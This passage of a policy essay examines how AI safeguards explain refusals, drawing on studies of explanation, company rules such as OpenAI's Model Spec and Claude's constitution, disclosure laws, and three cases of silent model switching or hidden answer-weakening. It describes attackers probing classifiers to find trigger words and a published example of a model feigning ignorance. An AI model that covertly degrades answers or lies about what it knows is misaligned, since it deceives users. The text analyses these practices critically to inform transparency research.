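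Researchers might get a rougher answer sooner from existing logs. Kireyev's method works for any feature of a reply that varies by chance when the question stays the same, which probably includes whether a refusal gives a reason. In either design, someone who took the request to another company's chatbot would disappear from the data.

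## Experiments on how much explanation people can use

Most experiments on chatbot refusals compare refusals that give a reason with refusals that don't. Researchers who study other automated systems have also varied the amount of explanation, and some have tested whether more of it helps people make better decisions. Much of this work predates today's chatbots, and in several studies more explanation led to worse results.

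### One grade, three explanations

Kizilcec (2016), in *How Much Information?*, studied 103 people taking an online course. Each had written an essay and graded it, and several classmates had graded it too. Software then adjusted the classmates' grades, because some people mark more harshly or less carefully than others. Kizilcec randomly varied what learners read beside the result:

- 39 learners read one sentence, which presented the result simply as the grade their peers had given.
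- 34 read that the software had adjusted the grade for bias and accuracy, with a short description of the method.
- 30 read the same description and also saw the individual grades and the adjustments.

Learners then rated how well they understood the grading, how fair and accurate it was, and how much they trusted their classmates to grade fairly. The table shows their average trust on a scale from 0 to 6. A grade counts as disappointing if it was more than two points below the learner's own.

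| Explanation | Disappointing grade | Other grades |
|---|---|---|
| One sentence | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| Procedure | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| Procedure and individual grades | 2.77 | 3.89 |

After the single sentence, disappointed learners trusted the system much less than the others did. Describing the procedure closed that gap, but adding the individual grades reopened it. Kizilcec suggests that the grades either confused people or drew their attention back to the result they disliked. The same could happen with a blocked request. A student who learns that a message scored 0.71 against a limit of 0.65 may start arguing about the difference of 0.06.

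The middle explanation mentioned "an expectation maximization algorithm with a prior for class grades", which few learners can have followed. Perhaps it helped because it told them that the software had corrected for harsh graders. The six groups averaged only 17 people, and Kizilcec compared disappointed learners with the others at each level instead of directly testing the drop from 3.72 to 2.77. The study is too small to show how much explanation is best, but it suggests that explanations matter most to people who have just had a bad result. That is a reason to explain a safeguard when it acts rather than describe it on every screen.

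A more recent randomised trial, *The Effect of Transparency on Students' Perceptions of AI Graders* (2026), found that students who received more information about an AI grader thought it was more accurate but were no more willing to let it grade their homework or exams.

### Seeing how a model works and missing its mistakes

Trust is a poor measure of whether an explanation helps, because people can trust a system that is wrong. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) measured decisions instead. In four experiments, 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with the help of a simple statistical model. Some saw the model's formula, including how many dollars it added for each bathroom, and others saw only its predictions. The formula used either two or eight features of the apartment. Everyone saw the same apartments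 and the same predicted prices.

People who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing what the model would predict, so in that sense they understood it. But they didn't follow its good predictions any more closely than people who saw only the output of the eight-feature model.

People who could see the model's formula were also worse at catching a serious mistake. The model added $350,000 per bathroom, so it badly overpriced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Those who saw the formula stayed closer to the inflated price than those who didn't, even though the formula showed the reason for the error. The result held when the researchers repeated the experiment with 750 new people and lower prices.

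This probably happened because the formula took up people's attention. In a later experiment, the researchers added a note saying that the apartment was unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula almost disappeared. People also caught more mistakes when they made their own estimate before seeing the model. A full account of a classifier could similarly distract a user from the one fact that matters, for example that the classifier misclassified a question about antidotes as one about poisoning.

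### Explanations that people can check

Overreliance means accepting an AI's answer when it is wrong. A user overrelies on a safety system by accepting a mistaken block as correct or a weakened answer as complete. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of being right. An explanation should therefore reduce overreliance only if it makes checking much easier.

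They tested this in five studies with 731 people, who had to choose which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. For some people it also highlighted a path to that exit. Whenever the AI was wrong, the highlighted path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could see the mistake.

Highlighting made no clear difference in small and medium mazes, but reduced overreliance in the largest, which took the most work to solve unaided. Written directions such as "left, up, right" contained the same information as the highlighting but helped no more than no explanation, presumably because following them was tedious. When the path changed colour after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer, though only 15 people saw that version. Raising the bonus for each correct maze from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced overreliance.

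By this reasoning, a blocked user needs an explanation they can check against something they already know. The pharmacology student knows what the question was about, so they can judge at once whether "this appeared to be a request for help with poisoning" is right. They have nothing to check a score of 0.71 against. The comparison with mazes is limited, though, because a safeguard's mistakes don't always show in its stated reason.

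Explanations from current chatbots seem to work more like the written directions. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that adding an explanation made people rely more on a chatbot's answers, both correct and incorrect. When people saw an explanation but no sources, they answered correctly 78.2% of the time if the chatbot was right and 17.2% of the time if it was wrong. Without an explanation, they did worse when the chatbot was right and better when it was wrong. Explanations also made people more confident and less likely to ask a follow-up question.

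Shortening the text doesn't necessarily fix this. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) compared a model's full reasoning, a summary, and an explanation that gave points for and against the answer. Of the three, the summary made people who knew something about a problem but weren't sure they could solve it most likely to accept a wrong answer. The points for and against helped them most. People who had no idea how to solve the problem did better with any of the explanations than with the solution alone. A short notice about a safeguard should therefore include a reason to doubt it, such as the fact that it sometimes blocks harmless questions.

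### Warnings about health answers

Some explanations are meant to make people trust a system less. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, randomly divided 500 American adults into five groups. The 116 people in one group saw only a standard disclaimer that AI can make mistakes. The other 384 first read a series of cards, each describing a risk and showing a health conversation in which a chatbot had answered badly. The cards covered either the general risks of language models or risks specific to health, and half the versions also explained how the models produce such errors. Everyone then viewed the same five scripted health conversations.

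On a five-point scale, trust in chatbots for health information averaged 2.73 among people who read the cards and 3.13 among those who saw only the disclaimer. The health-specific cards lowered trust more than the general ones. Explaining how the errors arise had no statistically significant effect, but its estimated effect was nearly as large as that of the health-specific framing (0.21 standard deviations against 0.26). The study therefore doesn't show that explaining mechanisms is less useful than giving health-specific context.

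Lower trust may be closer to what the system deserves. In the disclaimer group, people who knew least about language models trusted them most and were the most confident about when to use them. The cards lowered trust most among people with little knowledge, bringing their trust closer to that of better-informed people. But Zhou and colleagues measured knowledge with only two questions, and informed people may not have the right level of trust either.

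Zhou and colleagues didn't measure whether people accepted right answers and rejected wrong ones, so their study doesn't show whether people became better at deciding which answers to believe. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, 80 right and 20 wrong, and a user who used to believe them all rejects 20 after seeing a warning. A trust rating could fall by the same amount whether the user rejected the 20 wrong answers or rejected 20 right ones and still believed all the wrong ones.

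Participants rated how confident they were in deciding when to use a chatbot, and the cards made no significant difference (3.85 with them, 3.97 without). Confidence rose only among people who already knew more about AI. It fell most among people who dislike effortful thinking, which is a different trait from the need for closure that predicted annoyance with refusals. In written comments, many people said they would check important information, but few said what they would check or how.

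The cards seem to have made people more suspicious of some uses than others. They made people less inclined to prefer a chatbot to a search engine for medical questions and for help with a disability, but had no clear effect on preferences for advice about healthy living. For emotional companionship, people preferred chatbots whatever they had read. This pattern could reflect sound judgment, or the cards may have been less persuasive about risks that don't involve wrong facts.

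A company would face the same difficulty if it warned users that its answers about toxicology may leave out details. The warning might make a student distrust a correct paragraph about receptors without leading them to look in a textbook, so it should name a source they can check.

### Different readers

Technical knowledge changes how people interpret an explanation, but doesn't always help them interpret it better. In *The Who in XAI*, Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2024) showed participants videos of three robots crossing a field of boulders and lava to fetch food. The robots differed only in how they explained their moves. One gave reasons in plain English, one just named each move, and one displayed numbers. The numbers were the robot's estimates of how useful each possible move was, but the researchers didn't tell participants that, or which number belonged to which move.

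The participants were 96 students on an AI course and 83 people with no AI training, and both groups generally ranked the robot that gave reasons highest. But the AI students' odds of ranking the robot that gave numbers higher were about twice those of the other group, and they thought it more intelligent than the robot that named its moves. In explaining such rankings, *Explainability Pitfalls* (2021) reports that people with AI training associated numbers with logical reasoning even when they couldn't fully understand the numbers, while some people without it thought the numbers were a sign of intelligence because they couldn't understand them. The untrained group were paid online workers rather than students, so training may not be the only reason for the difference. Still, a developer who sees an unlabelled classifier score may gain confidence in the classifier without learning anything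 about it.

Recent attempts to match explanations to people's knowledge of AI have had mixed results. In *Explained, yet misunderstood* (2025), HR managers rated a recruiting tool with and without explanations, and explanations significantly improved the ratings only among managers with at least moderate AI literacy. But ratings rose by 0.2 to 0.3 points among managers with the lowest AI literacy and by roughly 0.3 to 0.4 among those with the highest, so the two groups may not really differ.

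In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed 128 people charts that explained an AI's predictions, with and without a plain-language commentary by a language model. The commentary raised people's rating of their own understanding from 3.61 to 3.96 out of 5 and their trust from 3.76 to 4.01. People who seldom used such charts gained most, so plain language may help those who get little from charts alone. However, Truss and colleagues didn't test whether anyone had understood correctly, and *Explanation Navigator* (2026) cites research in which people misinterpreted explanations they found easy to follow.

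The study whose system most resembles a safety classifier gives little support for finely tailoring explanations to users. In *User Characteristics in Explainable AI*, Nimmo, Constantinides and colleagues (2024) asked 149 people to review comments that an AI had labelled toxic or non-toxic, with the ten most influential words highlighted. Of the characteristics tested, only age and openness, a personality trait, had a detectable relation to how well people understood the system; previous experience with AI did not. One of the comments complained that people could no longer use the word "bastard". That word had a weight of 0.829, and the next most influential had 0.030, so the display that helps a reviewer would also show an abusive user which word to delete.

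It may also be hard to predict how much detail someone wants. In a survey of 58 people, *How Does Users' App Knowledge Influence the Preferred Level of Detail* (2025) found that most preferred a short text with moderate detail, and that knowing an app well didn't predict wanting more. Automatic tailoring can also fail. *Mind the Prompt* (2026) used language models to adapt explanations of automated plans to different audiences. Independent evaluators correctly identified the non-expert versions only 36.7% of the time in a construction example and 23.3% in an agricultural one.

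A simpler approach is to show everyone a short explanation and let them ask for more. Observations in *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) support this, since users often read only the first sentence of a long text and preferred guidance to seeing everything at once. Even AI experts complained of overload. The experimental evidence is weaker. *What Do People Want to Know About Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* (2025) compared giving people fixed explanations of a self-driving car's decisions, answers to their questions, both, or neither. People who got both had a median score of 68 on a test of AI literacy, against 64 for those who got neither, but the overall effect of explanation type narrowly missed statistical significance.

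### One blocked request at three lengths

Suppose a safeguard blocks the student's question about atropine. The company could show the first explanation below to everyone and put the others behind a "more" button. The wordings and the error rate are invented.

| Length | What the user reads | Likely reader |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence | "A safeguard blocked this question because it seemed to be about using poisons; if someone has been poisoned, call emergency services now." | Almost everyone, including a farm worker asking after a pesticide spill |
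| Paragraph | "An automated check looks for questions that could help someone poison people. It can't tell for certain why you are asking, and it sometimes blocks harmless questions, including ones about antidotes. If that has happened here, you can report the mistake below. A pharmacology textbook should explain how the antidote works." | The student, who thinks the block is a mistake and still needs an answer |
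| Technical detail | "The input classifier flagged the typed message as toxicology before the model wrote an answer. The attached file did not trigger it. In our tests, this version blocked 4% of harmless pharmacology questions." | The developer of a tutoring app who is looking for the cause of a fault, or a toxicologist who is often blocked |

The emergency advice has to come in the first sentence because many people will read no further. That sentence also names the suspected subject, so users can compare it with what they meant to ask. The paragraph gives them a reason to doubt the block and something to do about it. The technical version labels its one number so readers know what it measures.

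Zhou and colleagues also recommend short, relevant cues followed by optional detail, but none of these experiments tested such a design on blocked requests. A company could add this design to the randomised test of refusal notices suggested earlier, and count how many real mistakes people report.

A poisoner is likely to be curious enough to click a "more" button, so all three versions have to be safe for a poisoner to read. For that reason, none includes the score, the threshold or the words that raised the score. Even the sentence about the attached file reveals which part of the request to change, so a cautious company might show it only to developers it has identified.

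## What AI companies publish about their safety rules, and what the law requires

AI companies already publish guidance on what a model should tell someone it won't help. The two fullest documents are OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude, and the companies wrote them for different readers. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the company writes the Spec mainly for people, partly so that they can tell whether a strange reply is a bug or intended. Anthropic wrote *Claude's Constitution* mainly for Claude, which learns from it in training, and chose precision over accessibility.

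### What a model should say when it declines

OpenAI changed its preferred style of refusal in September 2025. Its older models typically give a short, neutral refusal such as "Sorry, I can't help with that." Since GPT-5, the company has preferred what it calls a safe completion, which gives the user a brief explanation of why the model can't answer in full, then as much help as is permitted. The pharmacology student would read a sentence about the limit, followed by the paragraph about receptors. This differs from partial compliance because the student learns that something has been left out.

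As an exception, if a user states an illicit purpose, such as a plan to poison a colleague, the model should simply refuse without explaining why.

The reason should also be short. In one of the Spec's examples, a user asks for racist jokes, and the model declines, says it doesn't write content that insults people for their race or ethnicity, and offers other jokes. OpenAI marks a reply that appeals to the model's conscience as preachy. Users who want to know more can ask. In another example, when a user asks why the model won't write erotica, it should answer that company policy prohibits sexually explicit content. Refusing without an explanation at that point counts as a violation. Users may have to ask, though, since few of the refusals that Li and colleagues collected cited a company's rules.

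Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude doesn't always have to explain why it is declining, but it should make clear that it is, and it should not pass off a deliberately weakened answer as its best. It should also tell users what it can't help with, even if a business has restricted the subject, so that they can look for help elsewhere. These rules cover what the model writes, not what a separate safeguard does to the answer. Even so, the hidden limits that Anthropic placed on Fable 5 and later withdrew are hard to reconcile with the spirit of the rules.

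Businesses that build on Claude can restrict it without explaining why, as long as the restriction plausibly has a legitimate purpose, so sometimes only the business can tell users the reason. Anthropic gives the example of an airline that tells Claude not to discuss the weather. Claude should assume that the airline wants to avoid seeming to predict delays, and tell a passenger who asks that it can't discuss the subject.

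The constitution is also a poor guide to individual refusals. Anthropic accepts that clear rules offer more transparency and predictability, but generally prefers to train Claude to use good judgment because rules fail in situations nobody foresaw. A toxicologist who read the whole document would learn what Claude is supposed to weigh, but often couldn't tell whether it would answer a particular question.

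Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI promises that its models will behave as its published rules describe. Anthropic warned that its models might not when it released the constitution in January 2026. OpenAI usually writes the Spec to describe how its models should behave up to three months later, so a user who checks a refusal against it may be reading a rule the model doesn't follow yet.

### What a model may keep secret

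OpenAI gives each part of its Model Spec a level of authority. The rule to protect confidential information has the highest level, so developers and users can't override it. The rule to explain refusals is a guideline, the lowest level, which context alone can override. A developer can therefore have the model refuse without giving a reason, and users can't make it reveal a private policy.

OpenAI says its models should treat system prompts, OpenAI's unpublished policies and their own hidden reasoning as private by default. It compares a model to a customer service agent who uses a training manual to answer questions but doesn't show it to customers or even confirm that it exists. Models can usually still tell users what they are, what they can do and which tools they have.

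OpenAI also ranks the model's options when a question touches on a secret. From best to worst, they are a good answer, a refusal, a lie of omission, an outright lie and revealing the secret. The ranking includes lies because refusals leak information. Someone could reconstruct a hidden instruction by guessing it word by word and treating each refusal as a sign of a correct guess.

OpenAI therefore approves of feigned ignorance in some cases. In one example, a user describes mixing three chemicals in a certain order and asks whether the model knows of any use for the procedure, hoping for confirmation that it makes a weapon. In the approved reply, the model says that it isn't aware of any, but that the procedure sounds like some kind of industrial synthesis. OpenAI labels this a lie of omission, but if the model has recognised the procedure, the reply is false.

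OpenAI expects such prompts to be extremely rare in normal use, and the person in the example is trying to trick the model. But a warehouse worker who found the same instructions on a bench might ask the same question and conclude from the model's feigned ignorance that they were harmless. Because OpenAI publishes the example, anyone can learn that its models may feign ignorance, but not when they are doing it. The model would protect the secret equally well if it answered every question about an unknown procedure, harmless or not, by declining to identify it and advising the worker to keep away and call a safety officer.

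The two companies also differ on what a business may hide. In OpenAI's example, a developer doesn't want users to know that its chatbot, Fred, is built on GPT-4. When a user asks, Fred may reply that it isn't sure, although OpenAI warns that misleading people can break its usage policies. Anthropic lets Claude decline to confirm which model a product uses, but Claude may not deny being Claude. Claude can also keep a system prompt confidential but shouldn't claim to have none, while OpenAI's models should avoid confirming or denying that confidential instructions exist.

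OpenAI promises more in its own consumer products. It has committed to being transparent with ChatGPT users about the important rules and the reasons behind them, including when it significantly changes the model's behaviour through system prompts or to comply with local law. It encourages developers to do the same but doesn't require it.

These details come from the Spec's October 2025 edition. OpenAI has since added principles for teenagers, which it announced in *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025), and revised the document again in August 2026. The changes listed in OpenAI's release notes don't mention refusals or confidentiality.

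### Prompts, policies and system cards

OpenAI treats its system prompts as private, but some other companies publish theirs. Anthropic does so for its Claude apps. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, began posting its prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub in May 2025, after an unauthorised edit had led Grok to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations.

A published prompt lets people check one part of an AI system, and they have to trust the company about the rest. When Grok posted antisemitic remarks that July, outsiders could see that xAI had deleted a line from the public prompt about not shying away from politically incorrect claims. But xAI traced the remarks to instructions that a separate code change had added.

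The disagreement between companies weakens the security argument for hiding a whole prompt. Prompts often leak anyway, because users can get a model to repeat them. A company may still have good reason to withhold specific lines, such as a description of how to recognise an attack.

Usage policies set out what customers may not do with a product. Anthropic set its latest revision to take effect on 12 November 2026. According to Business Today's *Anthropic tightens Claude AI rules on model abuse, elections, weapons and surveillance*, the revised weapons rules explicitly cover guidance software and the arming of drones, and the policy drops a blanket ban on personalised political campaigning. It also requires businesses that use Claude for decisions about matters such as health, finances or legal rights to disclose this use of AI to the people affected. The public can easily debate changes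 like these, but the student can't learn from a usage policy which permitted questions a classifier blocks by mistake.

Google publishes guidelines on what its Gemini app should avoid producing, a policy on prohibited uses, and model cards, which are similar to system cards. It tells developers more, since its API can report which category of harm led to a block. Developers can also choose how strict some of the filters are, but they can't switch off protections against the worst material, such as child sexual abuse.

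Meta has disclosed one safety mechanism almost completely. Anyone can download Llama Guard, its classifier for harmful requests and answers, along with the list of hazards it covers. Developers can use it to protect their own products, but attackers can also test thousands of wordings against it on a private computer, undetected. A company that relies on such a classifier has to assume that attackers have practised against it.

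Meta was less open about the rules for its own chatbots. In August 2025 Reuters obtained more than 200 pages of internal standards, including a passage that allowed romantic conversation with children. Meta confirmed the document was genuine and removed the passage after Reuters asked about it. Publishing that rule would not have helped anyone evade a safeguard. Keeping it private mainly protected the rule from criticism, and Fuller thought that making laws public prevents this, among other harms.

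In the table, a dash marks a point on which the documents described above contain no clear commitment.

| Company | Rules | Notice | Reason | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Model Spec and usage policies | The model should admit that an answer is incomplete; ChatGPT names the active model when asked | Brief, unless the user states an illicit purpose | System cards outline the safeguards but omit details that could help attackers |
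| Anthropic | Constitution, usage policy and the Claude apps' system prompts | Claude should make clear that it is declining; the company's apps label fallbacks | Optional | Papers describe the design of classifiers and give overall refusal rates |
| Google | Gemini guidelines and prohibited-use policy | The API reports blocks to developers | The API can name the category of harm | Developers can adjust some filters |
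| Meta | Usage policies; detailed chatbot standards were internal | – | Llama Guard names the hazard it detects | Llama Guard is available to download |
| xAI | Usage policy and Grok's system prompts | – | – | The prompts show instructions, not classifiers |

Companies rarely publish the thresholds and detection signals of the classifiers that protect their own chatbots. They also leave out some narrower rules. OpenAI acknowledges that the Spec doesn't contain every internal policy distinction, and the constitution refers to further guidelines on topics such as cybersecurity and jailbreaks but doesn't include them.

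Companies withhold thresholds because publishing them would help attackers, and some detailed policies because they contain dangerous information. OpenAI hides its models' reasoning partly because it may contain content that breaks its Model Spec, and partly for competitive reasons. None of these reasons applies to the number of harmless requests that a safeguard blocks.

### European law

The European Union's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, is the law that comes closest to requiring a reason for each decision. Under Article 17, a company must give a user a statement of reasons if it removes or restricts something they posted, or suspends their account, because the content is illegal or breaks the company's terms. The statement has to cover the relevant facts, the rule involved, any use of automation and how to appeal. It must be as precise as reasonably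 possible, but it doesn't have to include a classifier's score or threshold.

Article 17 probably does not cover an ordinary chatbot refusal. It applies to hosting services, which store information that users provide and want stored. When a chatbot refuses the student's question, it declines to write something new and removes nothing the student has posted. The case for applying Article 17 is stronger if a company takes down a conversation that a user has shared by public link, or a custom chatbot that a user has published. A lawyer could also argue that a chatbot hosts its users' saved conversations, in which case the company would have to give reasons for suspending an account.

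ChatGPT's search feature may come under another part of the act. OpenAI reported that the feature had about 120 million monthly users in the EU in 2025, above the 45 million at which the European Commission can designate a service as a very large search engine. Designation would require OpenAI to assess risks and undergo independent audits, but it wouldn't make Article 17 apply to refusals.

The act lets a designated company remove confidential information, or details that would make its service significantly more vulnerable, from the risk and audit reports it publishes. The company must then send regulators the complete reports and explain what it removed. This is Dan-Cohen's acoustic separation without giving the public a false message, because readers can know that a fuller version exists.

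The EU's AI Act requires little disclosure about refusals. Since August 2026, companies have had to tell people that they are dealing with an AI unless it is obvious. Since August 2025, companies that make general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation for regulators and give developers enough information to understand a model's capabilities and limits, with protection for trade secrets. Neither duty entitles the student to know why a question was blocked.

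A voluntary code of practice gives more detail on how companies can meet the act's requirements for the most powerful models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined. Signatories send the EU's AI Office a report on each model's risks and safeguards. They also publish a summary if the public needs the information to assess or reduce those risks, but leave out anything that would weaken the safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

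### American state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of the largest models. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, roughly those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report that includes a summary of their risk assessments.

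Companies can redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. As far as those concerns allow, they have to describe what kind of information they removed and why. They also have to keep the full version for five years. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A company can therefore withhold the threshold of its bioweapons classifier, but it can't claim to have a working classifier when it doesn't.

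SB 53 doesn't entitle individual users to an explanation. The student could read in a framework that the company screens for chemical weapons, but couldn't use the law to find out why it blocked a question about atropine.

Another California law, SB 243, has applied since January 2026 to companion chatbots, which can meet people's social needs and sustain a relationship with them. Operators must have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services, and must publish details of the protocol on their websites. Unlike SB 53, the law has no clause on redactions. But "details" is vague, so an operator could plausibly comply by describing what the chatbot does when it detects a crisis, without listing the phrases that trigger that response.

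Washington State's HB 2225, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires operators of companion chatbots to publish their self-harm protocols. It adds a requirement to publish how many times they referred users to crisis services in the previous year. That number doesn't help anyone evade detection, but it is hard to interpret alone. A low number could mean that few users were in crisis or that the chatbot missed most of those who were. Both states also have special rules for minors.

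### Singapore's chatbot card

The government guidance closest to users' needs is voluntary. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) wants public-facing chatbots to have an information card, like a medicine label. The card should answer four questions that came up in interviews with local users: what the chatbot can and can't do, how reliable and safe it is, what happens to users' data, and how to report a problem.

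The minimum is one substantive disclosure under each question. For example, a company could warn that the chatbot makes factual errors and that people should check its answers before making important decisions. A general statement such as "We take safety seriously" doesn't count. When users first open the chatbot, they should also see a short safety statement and a link to the card, and they should be able to reach the card from inside the chatbot afterwards. The company that runs the chatbot decides what else to disclose.

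IMDA accepts both commercial and security reasons for withholding information. A company whose safeguards give it a competitive advantage should still say what protections it has and how well they work, but needn't explain how it built them. It should withhold sensitive details that attackers could exploit. A business that uses another company's model only has to pass on information reasonably available to it, so a university with a tutoring app wouldn't have to vouch for tests that the model's maker ran privately.

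The suggestion most relevant to classifiers is that a company consider updating the card when it changes its filters so that the chatbot intervenes much more or much less often. Anthropic's new cybersecurity classifier of June 2026, which blocked more harmless coding, might have warranted an update. A dated note on the card would have shown programmers that the extra blocking came from a change in the safeguard rather than in their own work, without revealing what the classifier looked for.

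The card's main weakness is that a company can meet the minimum without telling users much about its safeguards. A warning about factual errors is enough to answer the card's whole question on reliability and safety. Companies that go further can describe how well their safeguards work without publishing any figures. The card also describes the chatbot in general, and IMDA doesn't ask companies to tell users when a safeguard acts on a particular request. The student could read that the chatbot treats some health questions differently and still not know that it had treated theirs that way.

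### Whether anyone reads the documents

IMDA argues for a short card because consumers rarely read terms of service, privacy policies or technical documents, and may not know where to find them. Research on older software supports this. In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (2014), Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen tracked about 48,000 people visiting the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two in a thousand shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those read very little of it.

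The documents AI companies publish are longer than most licences. Mor, Abend and colleagues (*Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*) put Claude's constitution at 84 pages, which would take most people a couple of hours to read. Joanne Jang, who worked on OpenAI's Model Spec, worried publicly that few people would have time to absorb it.

A document with few readers can still be useful, as Fuller argued about laws. Journalists and researchers can compare a company's promises with its conduct and publish what they find. OpenAI has made this easier by releasing tests that compare its models' behaviour with the Spec. But the student needs to know about one rule when it is applied, and is unlikely to look for it among thousands of others. Linking each refusal notice to the relevant paragraph would help more than linking to the whole document.

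Researchers could also test whether reading the rules helps people predict a chatbot's responses. They could give some people the Spec, some a one-page card and some nothing, then ask everyone how the chatbot would respond to 20 requests, including a few that its safeguards block by mistake. If people who had read the Spec predicted no better than the rest, it would not be warning ordinary users what the model will refuse, though it might still help experts hold OpenAI to account.

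## Three cases in which safeguards acted without telling the user

Between September 2025 and June 2026, three AI products drew public complaints over safeguards that didn't notify users. OpenAI switched ChatGPT users to a different model and users of Codex, its coding tool, to an older one. Anthropic planned to weaken some of Claude Fable 5's answers. The reasons users weren't told differed across the three cases, as did the results.

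### ChatGPT, September 2025

OpenAI announced in a September blog post that ChatGPT would pass some conversations to a different model when a user was in "acute distress". Later that month, subscribers complained that ChatGPT was switching models over much milder subjects. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, replied that OpenAI was testing a safety routing system (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). He said the system could send a single message on a sensitive or emotional topic to GPT-5 or to a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. The switch was temporary, and ChatGPT would name the active model if a user asked.

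The Decoder noted that Turley's phrase "sensitive and emotional topics" covered far more than acute distress. It also reported one user's test, in which both harmless personal messages and questions about the model's persona or awareness triggered the switch. A single test can't show how often this happened. But if the result was typical, OpenAI had announced one rule and enforced a broader one, much like Fuller's King Rex.

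Many of the complaints came from people attached to GPT-4o, an older model with a warmer manner. Nield reports in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* that users couldn't turn the routing off, and that one called the model menu "basically UI theater". Some compared the routing to parental controls in a house without children. These users had lost the choice of model they thought they were paying for, though the replacement wasn't necessarily weaker, since reasoning models often do better on hard questions.

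Turley's statement defended the routing but didn't promise a label or give a security reason for leaving one out, and it is hard to think of a good one. Anyone who wants to learn what triggers the switch can send a message, ask which model is active, change a few words and try again, which gives the same yes-or-no result as a label. A person who has never heard of the routing won't think to ask. Naming the model only on request therefore helps people who are probing the system but not most other users.

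### Codex, February 2026

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could automate serious cyberattacks, but couldn't rule it out after the model passed the thresholds on all three of the company's tests, so it treated the model as a high cybersecurity risk and added safeguards.

On the same day, OpenAI published *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), which warned that automated monitors would look for signs of suspicious activity and that people doing cybersecurity work might be affected. The passage, as quoted in a Hacker News thread started by usefulposter, didn't explain how. OpenAI sent affected users' requests to the older GPT-5.2.

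One paying subscriber discovered this a week later and described it in *Ask HN* (2026), another Hacker News thread. Codex had worked normally on the morning of 12 February, but in the afternoon it became much slower and seemed different. The subscriber switched on detailed logs and found GPT-5.2 listed as the model that had replied. Most people wouldn't have looked, because software slows down for many reasons. In *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, another user found the new model about three times slower than its predecessor and hoped it was just a launch-day problem.

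The notices seem to have been missing because OpenAI started switching people before it could tell all of them. According to its developer page, OpenAI had promised to add notices to every version of Codex within days. A forum member also quoted an OpenAI statement that developers using the API would get an error code naming the cyber policy if the company suspended their access to the model. OpenAI evidently didn't think that a notice would by itself endanger the safeguard.

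It is less clear how many people OpenAI flagged by mistake, or why. A commenter in usefulposter's thread wrote, second-hand, that a bug had flagged the wrong users and that OpenAI appeared to have fixed it. On its developer page, OpenAI acknowledges only that it may occasionally flag legitimate work, or work unrelated to cybersecurity, and asks users to report such cases. Mistakes caused by a bug should have stopped once OpenAI fixed it, but a classifier with a wide safety margin would keep making them. The subscriber who had checked the logs later wrote that the switch had happened again even after they verified their identity with OpenAI, which was supposed to restore access.

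According to the developer page, OpenAI was running some of its checks on whole accounts and planned to check individual requests instead in most cases. When a company restricts a whole account, a developer who wrote one security test may get the older model for a week of unrelated work. But an attacker learns little from the restriction, since any of the day's requests might have caused it. Checking each request avoids disrupting unrelated work, but lets an attacker who is testing different wordings learn much more from each notice.

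*Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that by April users could see a notice in the Codex app and the command-line program. One banner that Vaughan quotes warned of "multiple flags for possible cybersecurity risk" and slower responses, but still didn't mention a different model. Developers also kept reporting mistakes. One had only been reorganising user-interface code, and an OpenAI collaborator replied that the report would help tune the classifier. Vaughan concludes that false positives were common enough to disrupt everyday programming. Complaints on a public bug tracker can't establish that, because developers who have no problems don't file them, but they do show that people used the notices to contest decisions.

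The silent switches also made people suspicious of other things. The forum member who complained about false cybersecurity flags believed that OpenAI had been testing different models on subscribers without telling them. In usefulposter's thread, another person said that charging for one model and providing a worse one was stealing.

### Claude Fable 5, June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a 319-page system card. One paragraph described a safeguard against "frontier LLM development", meaning work on the most advanced language models. Its examples were building systems to train large models on raw text, spreading that training across many machines, and designing specialised chips. Fable 5 would still answer such requests, but Anthropic would make the answers less useful without telling the user. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026)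 preserves the paragraph's original wording.

Anthropic listed three ways of doing this. It could modify the prompt, so that the model received different text from what the user wrote. It could use steering vectors, sets of numbers added to the model's internal activations to shift its behaviour in a chosen direction. Or it could use parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains a small number of extra weights and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. A reader may not be able to tell from the answer that any of these methods was used.

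This was the only one of Fable 5's new safeguards that Anthropic hid. The ones for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation (training another model on Claude's answers) were visible from the start. A user who triggered one of them in Anthropic's apps saw that an Opus model was answering instead.

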